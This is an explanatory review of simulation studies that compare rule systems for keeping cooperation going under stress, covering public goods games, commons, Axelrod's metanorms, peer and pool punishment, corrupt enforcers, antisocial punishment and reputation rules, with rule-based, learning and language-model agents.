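# Which rule systems sustain cooperation under pressure in simulated societies

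## What these experiments test and how they work

A simulated society is a computer program in which many agents interact in a shared environment. Social scientists have built such programs for decades, mostly to see how large patterns, such as segregated neighbourhoods, arise from many small decisions. To study rules, some researchers give the agents laws, norms or a moral code, then make conditions harder, for example by cutting the food supply or adding a few newcomers who take all they can, and record whether the agents keep cooperating.

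The question behind this work is a comparative one. Given the same agents and the same stress, which rules keep cooperation going?

The logic of these experiments is easiest to see in one that doesn't involve morals. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) sets up a small market of four buyers and four sellers, with language models making every decision. The private values, costs and basic instructions are the same in each market. Only the rules of exchange differ, ranging from a central auction with sealed bids to one-to-one bargaining between random pairs. Any difference in outcomes must then come from the rules or from chance, so Chupilkin runs ten separate markets for each combination of rules and model to help tell the two apart. The same design can test norms, for example by giving one society a law with fines and another a custom of gossip.

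Chupilkin also counts as rules many things that programmers tend to treat as implementation details, such as who acts first, who sees what, and who may talk to whom. So a simulation can easily contain rules that its builder never thought of as rules.

### Rules, sanctions and stability

A normative system is a set of rules on how agents ought to act, together with whatever judges and enforces them. Adding a warden to enforce the rule "do not overfish" therefore creates a different normative system, even though the rule is unchanged.

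Legal rules are written, and an office enforces them, such as a court, a monitor, or a fund that pays for punishment. Moral rules are those that the agents hold or enforce themselves, for example by refusing to deal with a known cheat. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), a study of written rules for groups of language models, draws nearly the same distinction between legislation, which comes from outside, and social norms, which the participants sustain. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) instead separates explicit norms, which people can state in words, like laws, from implicit norms, which people follow without being able to state them, like how far apart to stand in conversation. An explicit rule is not always a legal one. Several experiments use a constitution, a written list of rules placed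 in every agent's instructions, which is explicit whether or not an office enforces it.

A sanction is a response to an agent's keeping or breaking a rule. *Noe* (2021), a model of norms and emotions, allows positive, negative and neutral sanctions, and the negative ones include scolding and a look of disgust. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) contrasts sanctioning with regimentation, which makes breaking the rule impossible. In a simulated fishery, for example, a program that regiments a quota rejects any catch above the limit, while one that sanctions violations accepts the catch and then deducts a fine. Because agents cannot break a regimented rule, testing one shows whether the rule is good but not whether agents would keep it.

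A destabilising pressure is a change or condition that makes breaking the rules more rewarding or following them harder. It may begin partway through a simulation, like a drought, or be present from the first round, like an unequal distribution of power.

"Stable" then has three senses, and they come apart more often than one might expect:

- cooperation persists while the pressure lasts
- cooperation recovers after a shock, even if it first gave way
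- no agent or group comes to dominate the rest, so that a balance of power remains

An all-powerful agent could in principle keep a fishery full by shutting everyone else out, which would be stability in the first sense but the opposite in the third. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform under events that threaten its joint welfare. This definition covers the first two senses but doesn't directly cover domination.

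### Two dilemmas

Nearly all the experiments use a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Two forms are common.

One experiment is the public goods game, in which six players each receive 10 tokens. Each player decides how many to keep and how many to put into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all six, including any who put in nothing.

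If all six players contribute everything, the pool holds 60 tokens, grows to 90, and returns 15 to each player. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 10, so all six do better under full cooperation than under none. But if one player keeps its 10 tokens while the other five contribute, the pool holds 50, grows to 75, and returns 12.5 to each player, including the one who gave nothing. That player, the free-rider, ends with 22.5 tokens, and the contributors end with 12.5 each.

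Each token contributed grows to 1.5 in the pool and is split equally among the six players, so each receives 0.25. The giver therefore loses 0.75, the other five gain 1.25 between them, and the group gains 0.5 overall, whatever the other players contribute. With *k* full contributors, each of them ends with 2.5*k* tokens and each free-rider with 10 + 2.5*k*. A contributor with fewer than three fellow contributors is worse off than if the scheme had not existed.

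The dilemma exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and 6. Above 6, contributing would benefit the giver as well as the group. Below 1, contributing destroys value. At 0.75, six players who contribute everything end with 7.5 tokens each, less than they started with. The same rule, such as "always contribute everything", can therefore help the group at one multiplier and harm it at another.

The other form is the commons, a shared resource such as a fishery or a pasture that regrows if its users harvest with restraint and collapses if they do not. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, explain it in terms of a stock, such as the fish in a lake, and a flow, the new fish that the stock produces. A sustainable harvest takes no more than the flow, so the stock does not shrink and can produce as many new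 fish next season. A larger harvest shrinks the stock, which then produces fewer new fish.

Restraint does not pay for the individual, for much the same reason as in the public goods game. Whoever takes an extra fish keeps the whole fish, while the damage to future catches falls on everyone. An agent that sees the trap coming cannot escape it alone, since it would give up its own catch and still suffer the collapse that the others cause. What the commons adds is memory. In the basic public goods game each round starts with fresh tokens, but a lake that agents emptied in round five is still empty in round six. (A later case, a fishery run by language models, puts this regrowth into an equation.)

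### Three kinds of simulated agent

*CoopEval* (2026), a test suite for cooperation among language models, traces the history of these experiments from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1980, through learning algorithms, to today's language models. That history includes three kinds of agent, and a researcher's choice among them matters a lot.

The oldest is the rule-of-thumb agent. It carries a fixed strategy, such as "contribute, and punish those who do not", and it never thinks. What changes is how many agents carry each strategy. In some models successful agents leave more offspring; in others agents copy one another. A common version of copying, which *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) uses, draws two agents, A and B, and lets A adopt B's strategy with probability

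$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_B - f_A)}}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are their payoffs and $\beta$ sets how strongly payoffs count. Take the contributor with 12.5 tokens and the free-rider with 22.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ the contributor switches to free-riding with a probability of about 73%, and the free-rider switches the other way with about 27%. At $\beta = 0$ both are coin tosses. A small rate of random mutation keeps the population from freezing once everyone has the same strategy.

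Such agents need little computing power, so a researcher can run huge populations over many generations, and sometimes solve the model on paper. However, *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that this kind of copying responds only to the payoff gap between two agents. Within one public goods group that gap is always 10 tokens, whether the multiplier is 1.5 or 3, so the imitators cannot respond to the multiplier. They learn which agents earn more than they do, but not what they themselves would have earned by acting differently. They also cannot read a law or invent a strategy that the researcher did not include, although mutation may recombine existing ones.

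Reinforcement-learning agents start by acting at random and, over many repetitions, adjust their behaviour towards whatever has earned more numerical reward. Perolat and colleagues place a group of them on a map of apple trees, where apples grow back faster if more apples remain nearby and never grow back in a patch picked bare. Each agent sees only the area around itself, earns reward for collecting apples, and can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The agents have to learn by trial and error how apples regrow and what the beam is useful for.

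This makes them good at finding tactics that no one wrote down, in worlds with space and time, but they fall short on language. A law can affect such an agent only through a change in its rewards or its world, and the researcher has to choose the numbers. Leibo and colleagues object that small shifts in the ordering of those numbers can change the result dramatically, and that there is seldom a principled way to pick them. They add that real sanctions work largely by influencing bystanders. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully does nothing to the prime minister, but the friend learns what counts as disgraceful. That effect is hard to represent with a standard reward signal.

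The newest kind is the language-model agent, in which a large language model reads a description of the agent's situation and chooses what the agent does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the text for the model, processes the answer and keeps track of what has happened so far. A second program usually enforces the rules of the simulated world. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a software library in which agents state in plain English what they want to do and a "game master" determines what happens. The game master also tracks quantities such as money, so that no agent can spend what it does not have.

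These agents can understand a written law as a law, argue about it, propose an amendment, and make and break promises. But Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that the agents work by predicting how a text continues, with no payoff to maximise. An incentive therefore affects them only to the extent that the words describing it change the likely continuation. Their training data also covers the textbook games. Vezhnevets and colleagues consider it invalid simply to ask a model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has been trained on so many papers about that game, and many researchers therefore put the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a tendency of these agents to act as one "average persona", which is a problem for simulating a society whose members differ widely in honesty. How far any of the three kinds stands in for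 people is a separate question of validity.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) runs the same commons model first with rule-based agents and then with language models.

### The parts of an experiment

An experiment of this type has a population, an environment, rules, a pressure, an outcome measure and repeated runs, whatever kind of agents it uses. All six parts are easy to identify in the study by Niranjani and colleagues.

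The population is six agents in two teams of three, all using the same language model. One of the environments is the public goods game above, played for 40 rounds with two additions. Players can spend tokens to punish another player, who loses three tokens for each one spent, and an overseer program removes the poorest player every ten rounds. The removals change the dilemma. Only three players share the pool in the last ten rounds, so a token then returns 0.5 to its giver instead of 0.25. Relative wealth also decides who stays in throughout the game, which favors free-riders unless someone punishes them.

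The experiment compares three groups of agents. The first has no constitution. The second writes its own, with each agent proposing up to two amendments every ten rounds and all agents voting by majority. The third gets a constitution that an automated search found beforehand and that stays fixed throughout. To add pressure, Niranjani and colleagues lower the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.0 and then to 0.75, without changing the third group's constitution.

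Across the wider literature, researchers have applied six main kinds of pressure:

- scarcity, including sudden damage to the resource
- noise, when agents act by mistake or hold false information about one another
- newcomers who free-ride or over-harvest
- unequal power, such as a right to harvest first
- corruption of those who judge or enforce
- changed incentives, under which an old rule no longer fits

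Whether something counts as a rule or a pressure depends partly on the researcher. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) creates unequal power through turn order and harvesting rights, and treats that inequality as the pressure to withstand. Chupilkin would instead classify turn order as an institution.

Outcome measures deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Niranjani and colleagues compute a single stability score, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*, with a floor of zero. *P* is productivity, *V* is the share of agents that survive, and *C* is the harm done, which in the public goods game means free-riding within a team. Because the overseer removes four of the six agents, *V* cannot exceed a third and the score cannot exceed 0.60. Other weights could rank the same societies differently.

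Perolat and colleagues use four separate measures. Efficiency is the total reward. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which comes early if they strip the resource at the start. Peace is how much of the time agents spend in play rather than knocked out by a beam. Separate measures are useful because equality alone cannot distinguish a thriving society from a failed one. In the public goods game, equality is a perfect 1 both when all six players contribute and when none do, and about 0.90 when there is a single free-rider.

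Recovery takes a different sort of measurement, because one has to know how the society would have fared if nothing had gone wrong. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. For each shock they compute

$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which the shock arrives, $\Delta t_f$ the time the society takes to reach its lowest point, and $\Delta t_r$ the time allowed for recovery. *F* and *G* are its welfare during the fall and the recovery, as fractions of welfare in the undisturbed run. Suppose the shock comes at step 100, the fall lasts 50 steps at 60% of normal, and the recovery lasts 100 steps at 80%. The score is (100 + 30 + 80) / 250, or 0.84. If the same shock came at step 500, the score would be 0.94, because the steps before the shock count at 100%. Two normative systems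 are therefore comparable on this scale only if the shock arrives at the same step in both.

Researchers repeat each simulation because two runs of the same society can end differently, depending on which mutation appears or which word a language model produces. A run is one complete execution of a simulation from one random starting point, or seed. Niranjani and colleagues use ten seeds per condition. Cost often limits the number of runs. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* reports 100 runs for some conditions, but limits its language-model societies to ten trials each and 50 rounds to contain the cost of calling the models.

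## Punishment by peers and by a standing authority

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Robert Axelrod studied whether agents who can punish one another will keep a rule that no standing authority enforces. He based his conclusions on only five short runs of each of two models. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both models, ran each a thousand times, and reversed one of his two conclusions.

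The agents in these models all follow rules of thumb. In later cases, the agents are language models that choose the sanctions, are subject to punishment rules developed by evolutionary search, or hold office and abuse their power.

### Axelrod's norms game

Each of 20 agents gets one chance per round to break the norm. An offence gives the offender 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19 agents. Keeping the norm changes nobody's score. If everyone offends, each agent gains 3 points and loses 19, ending the round at −16, compared with 0 if nobody offends.

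Before each chance to commit an offence, the program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given bystander will see the offence. The agent knows *S* when it decides whether to offend. A witness can then punish the offender, which takes 9 points from the offender and 2 from the witness.

Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It offends whenever its boldness is greater than *S*, and its vengefulness, *V*, is the probability that it punishes an offence it has seen. Both traits start at random and take one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. After each generation of four rounds, agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Each of the six bits that encode a strategy has a 1% chance of flipping.

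An offence earns the offender 3 points. Each of the 19 potential witnesses sees it with probability *S* and, having seen it, punishes it with probability *V*, the witness's vengefulness. Each punishment takes 9 points from the offender, so the expected penalty is 171*SV*, and the offender loses points on average once *SV* exceeds 3/171, or about 1.8%.

Selection depends on how an agent does relative to the others, though, and each of them loses 1 point from the offence and spends 2*SV* on average to punish it. The offender's expected lead over them is therefore

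$$(3 - 171SV) - (-1 - 2SV) = 4 - 169SV$$

which turns negative once *SV* exceeds 4/169, or about 2.4%. If bystanders have an even chance of seeing the offence, a vengefulness of 4.7% is enough to deter it. If they have a one in ten chance, it takes 24%. And when *S* is below 2.4%, the offence pays even if everyone punishes everything they see.

Deterrence takes fairly little vengefulness, but the burden falls on the agents that punish. In a population where everyone offends at every chance, an agent that punishes every offence it sees will catch about half of the 19 offences and lose 19 points a round by punishing them. A second-order free-rider, which keeps the norm but leaves all the punishing to others, gets the same protection without that loss.

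Axelrod's five runs of this model lasted 100 generations each and ended in three different ways, but he judged that the norm would collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with a thousand runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed. They also proved that, if the traits can vary continuously, full boldness with zero vengefulness is the only state that a lone mutant cannot invade.

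Axelrod's remedy was the metanorm of punishing anyone who sees an offence and lets it pass. Metapunishment takes 9 points from the target and 2 from the punisher, the same as ordinary punishment. The chance that a third agent notices the lapse is again *S*, and whether that agent punishes it again depends on its trait *V*. With the metanorm, the norm took hold in all five runs. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent offences if the society starts out favourably enough.

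### What longer runs did to the metanorm

After 100 generations, Galan and Izquierdo found the norm established in almost every run, as Axelrod had. Over the following hundreds of thousands of generations, the norm usually collapsed. The favourable start did not affect the long-run outcome, because mutation can move the population from any state to any other.

The metanorm does create a second stable state, with full vengefulness and a boldness of 4/169 (the break-even point worked out above), but leniency can undermine it. Eighteen other agents might notice a witness sparing an offender, so the expected penalty for leniency is 18 × 9 × *SV*, or 162*SV*, while punishing lowers the witness's payoff by 2. Even in a fully vengeful population, a witness does better by being lenient when *S* is below 1/81, or about 1.2%. When boldness is very low, the only offences left are the ones that are hardest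 to see. Anyone who spares such an offender is unlikely to get caught, so lenient agents do better, average vengefulness falls, leniency becomes safe for more visible offences too, and boldness rises again.

Some of the damage is also due to chance. Boldness comes in steps of one seventh, so the nearest available value to 4/169 is zero, and an agent with zero boldness never offends. When nobody offends, all agents have the same score and vengefulness has no effect on who reproduces. Vengefulness can then drift downwards until an offence occurs and there are too few punishers left to deter the next one.

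Galan and Izquierdo then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | It collapsed much sooner and seldom recovered |
| Metapunishment at a tenth of the price (0.9 for the target, 0.2 for the punisher) | It collapsed quickly and for good |
| A random tournament, in which the better of two randomly drawn agents reproduces | It collapsed quickly, with a long-run probability close to one |
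| An offence earns 10 instead of 3 | It held in almost all runs |

The second change cuts the penalty for leniency to a tenth, so the expected penalty is only 16.2*SV*. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 2, so it is worthwhile only if *SV* exceeds 12%. But in a fully vengeful population, offending is worthwhile only when *S* is below 2.4%. Leniency is therefore always the better choice, and the second stable state disappears.

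Under a metanorm, a rule that agents keep testing can be easier to enforce than one that hardly anyone breaks. This explains the last result, which is surprising because a greater temptation should make a norm harder to keep. The greater temptation raises the break-even point from 4/169 to 11/169, so agents attempt offences that are somewhat easier to see. Witnesses who let these offences pass are then easier to catch, and vengefulness stays high.

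Galan and Izquierdo defend long runs of a fixed model against the possible objection that we learn little from them because no real society stays the same for a million generations. They argue that the model doesn't fix the length of a generation. They add that a short run can only show whether the metanorm delays collapse, and that we hardly need a model for that. The objection also doesn't apply to the changes that make the norm collapse quickly.

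In a metanorms game, the points lost through metapunishment decide the result before any agent acts, as the multiplier does in a public goods game. In Axelrod's version, a single agent can suffer up to 342 metapunishments in a round and lose 3,078 points, when the temptation to defect is worth 3. Galan and Izquierdo find smaller losses more realistic, since people may complain about a latecomer but seldom complain as loudly about colleagues who said nothing. The metanorm also works only because one trait governs both kinds of punishment. If agents could punish offenders without also punishing the lenient, they could avoid the points lost on the second kind of punishment, and Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm would then last under any settings.

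They don't hold any of this against Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such tests in 1986.

### A fund for punishment

Axelrod's punishers act individually after an offence. Under pool punishment, agents instead contribute in advance to a fund for fining offenders, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) models competition between the two arrangements.

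The standard population has 100 agents, and random groups of five play a public goods game. Each contributor puts in 1 unit, which the program triples and divides only among the other four members. Each member nets 2 units if all contribute and 0 if none do. Agents can also stay out of the game and earn a guaranteed 1 unit. They copy one another using the imitation formula given earlier and occasionally switch to a random strategy.

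Let *k* be the number of contributors, punishers included, among an agent's four partners. When all five take part, the payoffs are:

| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contributor who never punishes | 0.75*k* − 1 |
| Defector | 0.75*k*, minus 0.7 for each punisher in the group |
| Peer-punisher | 0.75*k* − 1, minus 0.7 for each defector in the group |
| Pool-punisher | 0.75*k* − 1 − 0.7 |
| Abstainer | 1 |

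Punishment by peers and punishment by a standing authority both deter defection. A single defector among four punishers of either kind earns 3 but loses 2.8 to punishment, ending with 0.2, while each punisher ends with 0.55.

The difference appears when there is nobody to punish. Five peer-punishers then earn 2 each. If one gives up punishing and only contributes, it also earns 2, so imitation neither favours nor removes it. These second-order free-riders can multiply by chance until too few punishers remain to stop a defector. This resembles the drift that undid Axelrod's metanorm.

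Five pool-punishers earn only 1.3 each, because the fee of 0.7 is due whether or not anyone offends. Here the fee takes more than a third of what cooperation produces. It also makes second-order free-riding more tempting, because a plain contributor among four pool-punishers avoids it and earns 2.

But the fund makes these agents easier to spot. Members pay before the game begins, so it is clear who has not paid even when everyone contributes to the public good. Peer-punishers can identify a shirker only when someone defects and the shirker fails to punish them. If the fund fines non-payers as heavily as defectors, the payoff for agents who contribute to the public good but not to the fund drops from 2 to −0.8, below the 1.3 of those who pay.

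Neither peer nor pool punishment can get started if everyone has to play. A lone peer-punisher among four defectors earns −3.8 and a lone pool-punisher −1.7, while the defectors around them earn 0.05. If agents can stay out, abstainers earn a safe income of 1, so they do better than a population of defectors and replace it. Once most agents abstain, groups are small, and a few contributors or punishers who happen to meet earn more than 1, so others copy them. Plain contributors soon attract defectors again and the cycle starts over, but each cycle gives punishers another chance to establish themselves.

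For this to work, a society of punishers must earn more than abstainers do. With *c* for the contribution, *r* for the multiplier, σ for the safe income and *G* for the fee, Sigmund and colleagues require

$$0 < \sigma < (r-1)c \quad \text{(peer)} \qquad\qquad 0 < \sigma < (r-1)c - G \quad \text{(pool)}$$

With the numbers above, the condition becomes 1 < 2 for peer punishment and 1 < 1.3 for pool punishment, so both meet it. A fee of 1 or more would rule out pool punishment.

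The supplement by Sigmund and colleagues derives how often each strategy prevails in the long run, assuming that agents always copy whoever earns more and seldom experiment:

| Punishment available in a voluntary game | No fines for second-order free-riders | Fines for second-order free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | Pool-punishers 1/7 of the time; contributors, defectors and abstainers 2/7 each | Pool-punishers all the time |
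| Peer only | Peer-punishers about 94% of the time | The same |
| Both | Peer-punishers about 95% of the time | Pool-punishers all the time |

Second-order fines don't help peer-punishers here because individuals try new strategies so rarely that the population never holds more than two strategies at once. The fines require a group that contains a peer-punisher, a defector and a contributor who doesn't punish, and such a group never forms.

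The 94% figure also obscures some instability. In a sample run where agents experimented more often, peer-punishers prevailed most of the time, but second-order free-riders occasionally replaced them, followed by defectors and then abstainers, before peer punishment returned. If agents switch to a random strategy about 1% of the time, cooperation under peer punishment collapses and abstainers dominate. Pool punishment with second-order fines withstands far more random switching, but its members earn 1.3, whereas peer-punishers would earn 2.

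### How far the result travels

Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that the need for an exit restricts the range of applications. An exit may not be enough, either. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) reports that pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations even when participation is optional. It proposes a matching fund that rewards cooperation. The reward gets pool punishment started and then disappears, after which fines on second-order free-riders are enough to sustain it.

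Later models give more support to the need for second-order fines. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) places agents in a structured population, where they interact only with neighbours. Pool punishment lasts only if the fines on second-order free-riders are heavy enough to stop them from prevailing, and the change from failure to success is abrupt. In *Sanctions as honest signals*, Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) find that, without signals, pool punishment requires the same two conditions that Sigmund and colleagues identified, second-order fines and freedom to opt out. They argue that paying for an institution in advance can be a signal, visible before anyone has free-ridden, and that this can be crucial to whether such institutions evolve.

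*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) describes a partial exception, in which the fund fines only defectors. With strong fines and a structured population, contributors, defectors and pool-punishers replace one another in a cycle, so neither defection nor cooperation takes over permanently. Whether that counts as stability depends on which of the earlier senses is meant.

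Others have tried to lower the fixed cost. In *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, Ohdaira (2022) has each punisher pay into the fund with a probability that depends on the gap between its own payoff and its opponents' average. Ohdaira reports that this outperforms earlier versions of both pool and peer punishment.

Forty years after Axelrod's paper, modellers are still working on who should cover the punisher's costs in peer punishment. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) lets the game respond to the current state of the population. Cooperation improves whatever the cost of punishing or the size of the fine, but second-order free-riding eases only partly and under certain conditions. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026)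 applies the same idea by making the multiplier depend on how common the strategies are.

A population could also vote for an authority, as agents do in *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* when they adopt costly punishment institutions. However, the survival of these institutions is threatened if the group that decides on punishment doesn't match the scale of the public good. Sigmund's model can't represent this political condition because it has a single population and random groups.

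### Bribing the enforcer

Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the question of who polices the enforcers, and their payoffs leave room for bribery. In the earlier example, a single defector among four pool-punishers ends with 0.2 after fines of 2.8. If it instead bribes the four with a total of 1, split equally, to waive the fines, it keeps 2 and each punisher gets 0.8 instead of 0.55. All five are better off than under honest enforcement, and defection now has the highest payoff in the group.

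A larger bribe would have the opposite effect. With a bribe of 2.5, the defector keeps only 0.5 while each punisher gets about 1.18, so the defector would have done better by joining the punishers.

*Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026) finds a similar turning point in a network of taxpayers and regulators. When the bribery ratio, which sets how much evaders pay in bribes, is below 0.06, honest taxpayers and fair regulators dominate. Above that, bribes compensate regulators for the risk of taking them, and corrupt regulators spread. Past about 0.45, evasion becomes more expensive than paying tax, and corrupt regulators lose their income. The exact thresholds are specific to this model, but the pattern suggests that moderate bribes are the most dangerous, because both sides profit.

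*Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022) describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which leaders could punish group members. Stronger leaders raised contributions when the public good had weak economic potential and bribery was impossible, but lowered them once bribery was possible. In the paper's own model, the harm from corruption depends on how inclined cooperators and defectors each are to bribe, and the benefit of a strong leader depends on the economic potential. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a corruptible leader, while the model helps explain why the effect of a strong leader might differ between economies.

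*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* addresses a problem with Sigmund's result that central punishment displaces peer punishment and works well. Many highly authoritarian states have little cooperation, and states with generous public goods tend to rely more on citizens who sanction one another. In the paper's model, agents can bribe the central institution, and this corruption drives the emergence of peer punishment. On this view, peer punishment is more than a primitive stage on the way to a police force, because peers can still punish someone who has bribed the authority.

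Citizens could also monitor the authority, but doing so lowers their own payoff. In the model in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019), the institution stays honest and cooperation holds while agents monitor it. An agent that then stops monitoring raises its payoff and loses nothing, so others copy it. With fewer agents monitoring, bribery becomes profitable, free-riders go unpunished and cooperation breaks down, until monitoring is worthwhile again. These cycles either continue or gradually die down, depending on the conditions. Ulf Dieckmann, one of the modellers, draws the practical lesson in a statement by IIASA (2019), an Austrian research institute, that vigilance has to continue despite the burden, even when corruption seems low.

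This resembles Axelrod's metanorm, which also decayed while there was nothing to punish. Enforcement whose intensity changes with the level of cooperation has a related weakness. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025), some settings lead to either full cooperation or full defection depending on the starting point, some to partial cooperation, and others to endless cycles in which cooperation and enforcement rise and fall.

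Cooperation can persist alongside corruption. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019), defectors only sometimes offer bribes and pool-punishers only sometimes accept them. Cooperators, defectors and punishers can then coexist in constant proportions.

*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) uses "corruption" differently, to mean that punishers free-ride and escape punishment themselves. Earlier models had shown that this privilege can sustain cooperation, because it gives punishers a reason to keep punishing. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin add small payments from cooperators to punishers, which destabilise the corrupt society and spread honest punishment, even if some agents remain more powerful than others. In effect, the payments replace free-riding as the punishers' reward. The resulting society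 is highly stable and better off. This is encouraging, but the model doesn't include defectors who try to offer punishers more than cooperators pay.

### Punishment aimed at cooperators

Antisocial punishment targets agents because they cooperate, unlike the punishment described so far, which targets agents who broke a rule, even if the rule was only to pay the fund's fee. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites public goods experiments with sixteen pools of human participants, in which antisocial punishment was widespread. Sigmund and colleagues note that their model excludes it.

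A crucial step in the argument depends on this exclusion. Punishers gain a foothold because the first few contributors in a population of abstainers do well. Suppose that abstainers could fine contributors, and that each fine took 0.7 from both the abstainer and the contributor. Two contributors who met three such abstainers would each earn 2 from the game and lose 2.1 in fines, for a net of −0.1. The three abstainers would lose income too, but contributors are rare, so most abstainers would never meet one and would keep their full income of 1. Nobody would copy the contributors, so cooperation would never start.

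Evolutionary models that include every punishment strategy behave this way. According to the same 2025 paper, most antisocial punishers in the optional game are abstainers, and the fines they impose protect them from invasion by cooperators. Allowing every kind of punishment can eliminate punishment's benefit to cooperation.

In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) test whether institutions fare any better. They allow every possible strategy in a public goods game with punishment, including those that seem to make no sense. Coordinated punishment still emerges from individual interactions, but antisocial and opportunistic agents limit how long it lasts. Antisocial punishers can also coordinate, and they can undermine cooperation when agents have no suitable way to make their behaviour conditional. A standing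 authority therefore does not by itself protect cooperation, because antisocial punishers can use it too if they control it.

*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) models a spatial public goods game in which agents either cooperate or defect, and either punish those who do the opposite or leave them alone. Defectors who punish cooperators lower their own payoff, so other defectors become second-order free-riders by not punishing. These free-riders form a layer around the punishing cooperators and shield them from the defectors who do punish. Second-order free-riding, which weakens prosocial punishment when cooperators do it, here protects it from antisocial punishment.

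This rescue works only if agents interact with their neighbours, because a protective layer cannot form when groups are random, as they are in Sigmund's model. Antisocial punishment must also lower the punisher's payoff enough that some defectors leave it to others. In the political setting of the 2025 paper, the public declines to defend its institutions and penalises those who do. For some parameter values, that public and the agents who disrupt the institutions can each invade the other.

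## Moral rules for judging reputations when information is unreliable

Punishing an offender usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, which is why second-order free-riders kept undermining the arrangements in the previous section. Indirect reciprocity relies instead on refusing to help, which lets the refuser keep what they would have given up by helping. Agents help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, and third parties later help the helpers in return. Agents therefore need a moral rule for deciding whose reputation is good, and that rule is the normative system being tested.

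### The donation game and its judges

In the donation game, the program picks two agents at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor either gives up *c* so that the recipient gains a larger amount *b*, or does nothing. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, two agents who each give once and receive once gain 4 each. But refusing always leaves the donor 1 better off in that round, and the two may never meet again.

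A judging rule takes the donor's act and the recipient's standing and returns a new reputation for the donor. Here are three well-known rules:

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

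Suppose Bob has a bad reputation and Ann, who has a good one, refuses to help him. Under image scoring, only the refusal counts, so Ann gets a bad reputation and the next donor refuses her. She saves 1 but loses 5, so she would have done better to help Bob. If everyone reasons this way, defectors keep receiving help. Under simple standing and stern judging, Ann's refusal is justified and she keeps her good reputation. These two rules differ only if she helps Bob, which leaves her reputation good under simple standing but makes it bad under stern judging.

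*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reports theorists' finding that image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation once agents sometimes fail to give the help they intended. One such failure gives a donor a bad reputation, and everyone who then refuses to help her gets a bad reputation too.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all the possible rules for better ones (described in Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018, *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*). They let the verdict also depend on the donor's previous reputation, which gives eight situations to judge and 2⁸ = 256 judging rules. Combining these with the rules for when a donor should help gives 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, now called the "leading eight", maintain cooperation. All eight agree that helping a good recipient makes the donor good, that refusing one makes the donor bad, and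 that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. These judgments cover five of the eight situations, and the leading eight are the 2³ ways of judging the other three. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring.

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) asked how complex a rule needs to be to sustain cooperation, and let judgments also depend on agents' past reputations. Stern judging, which ignores past reputations, produced the most cooperation (over 90%) for the least complexity.

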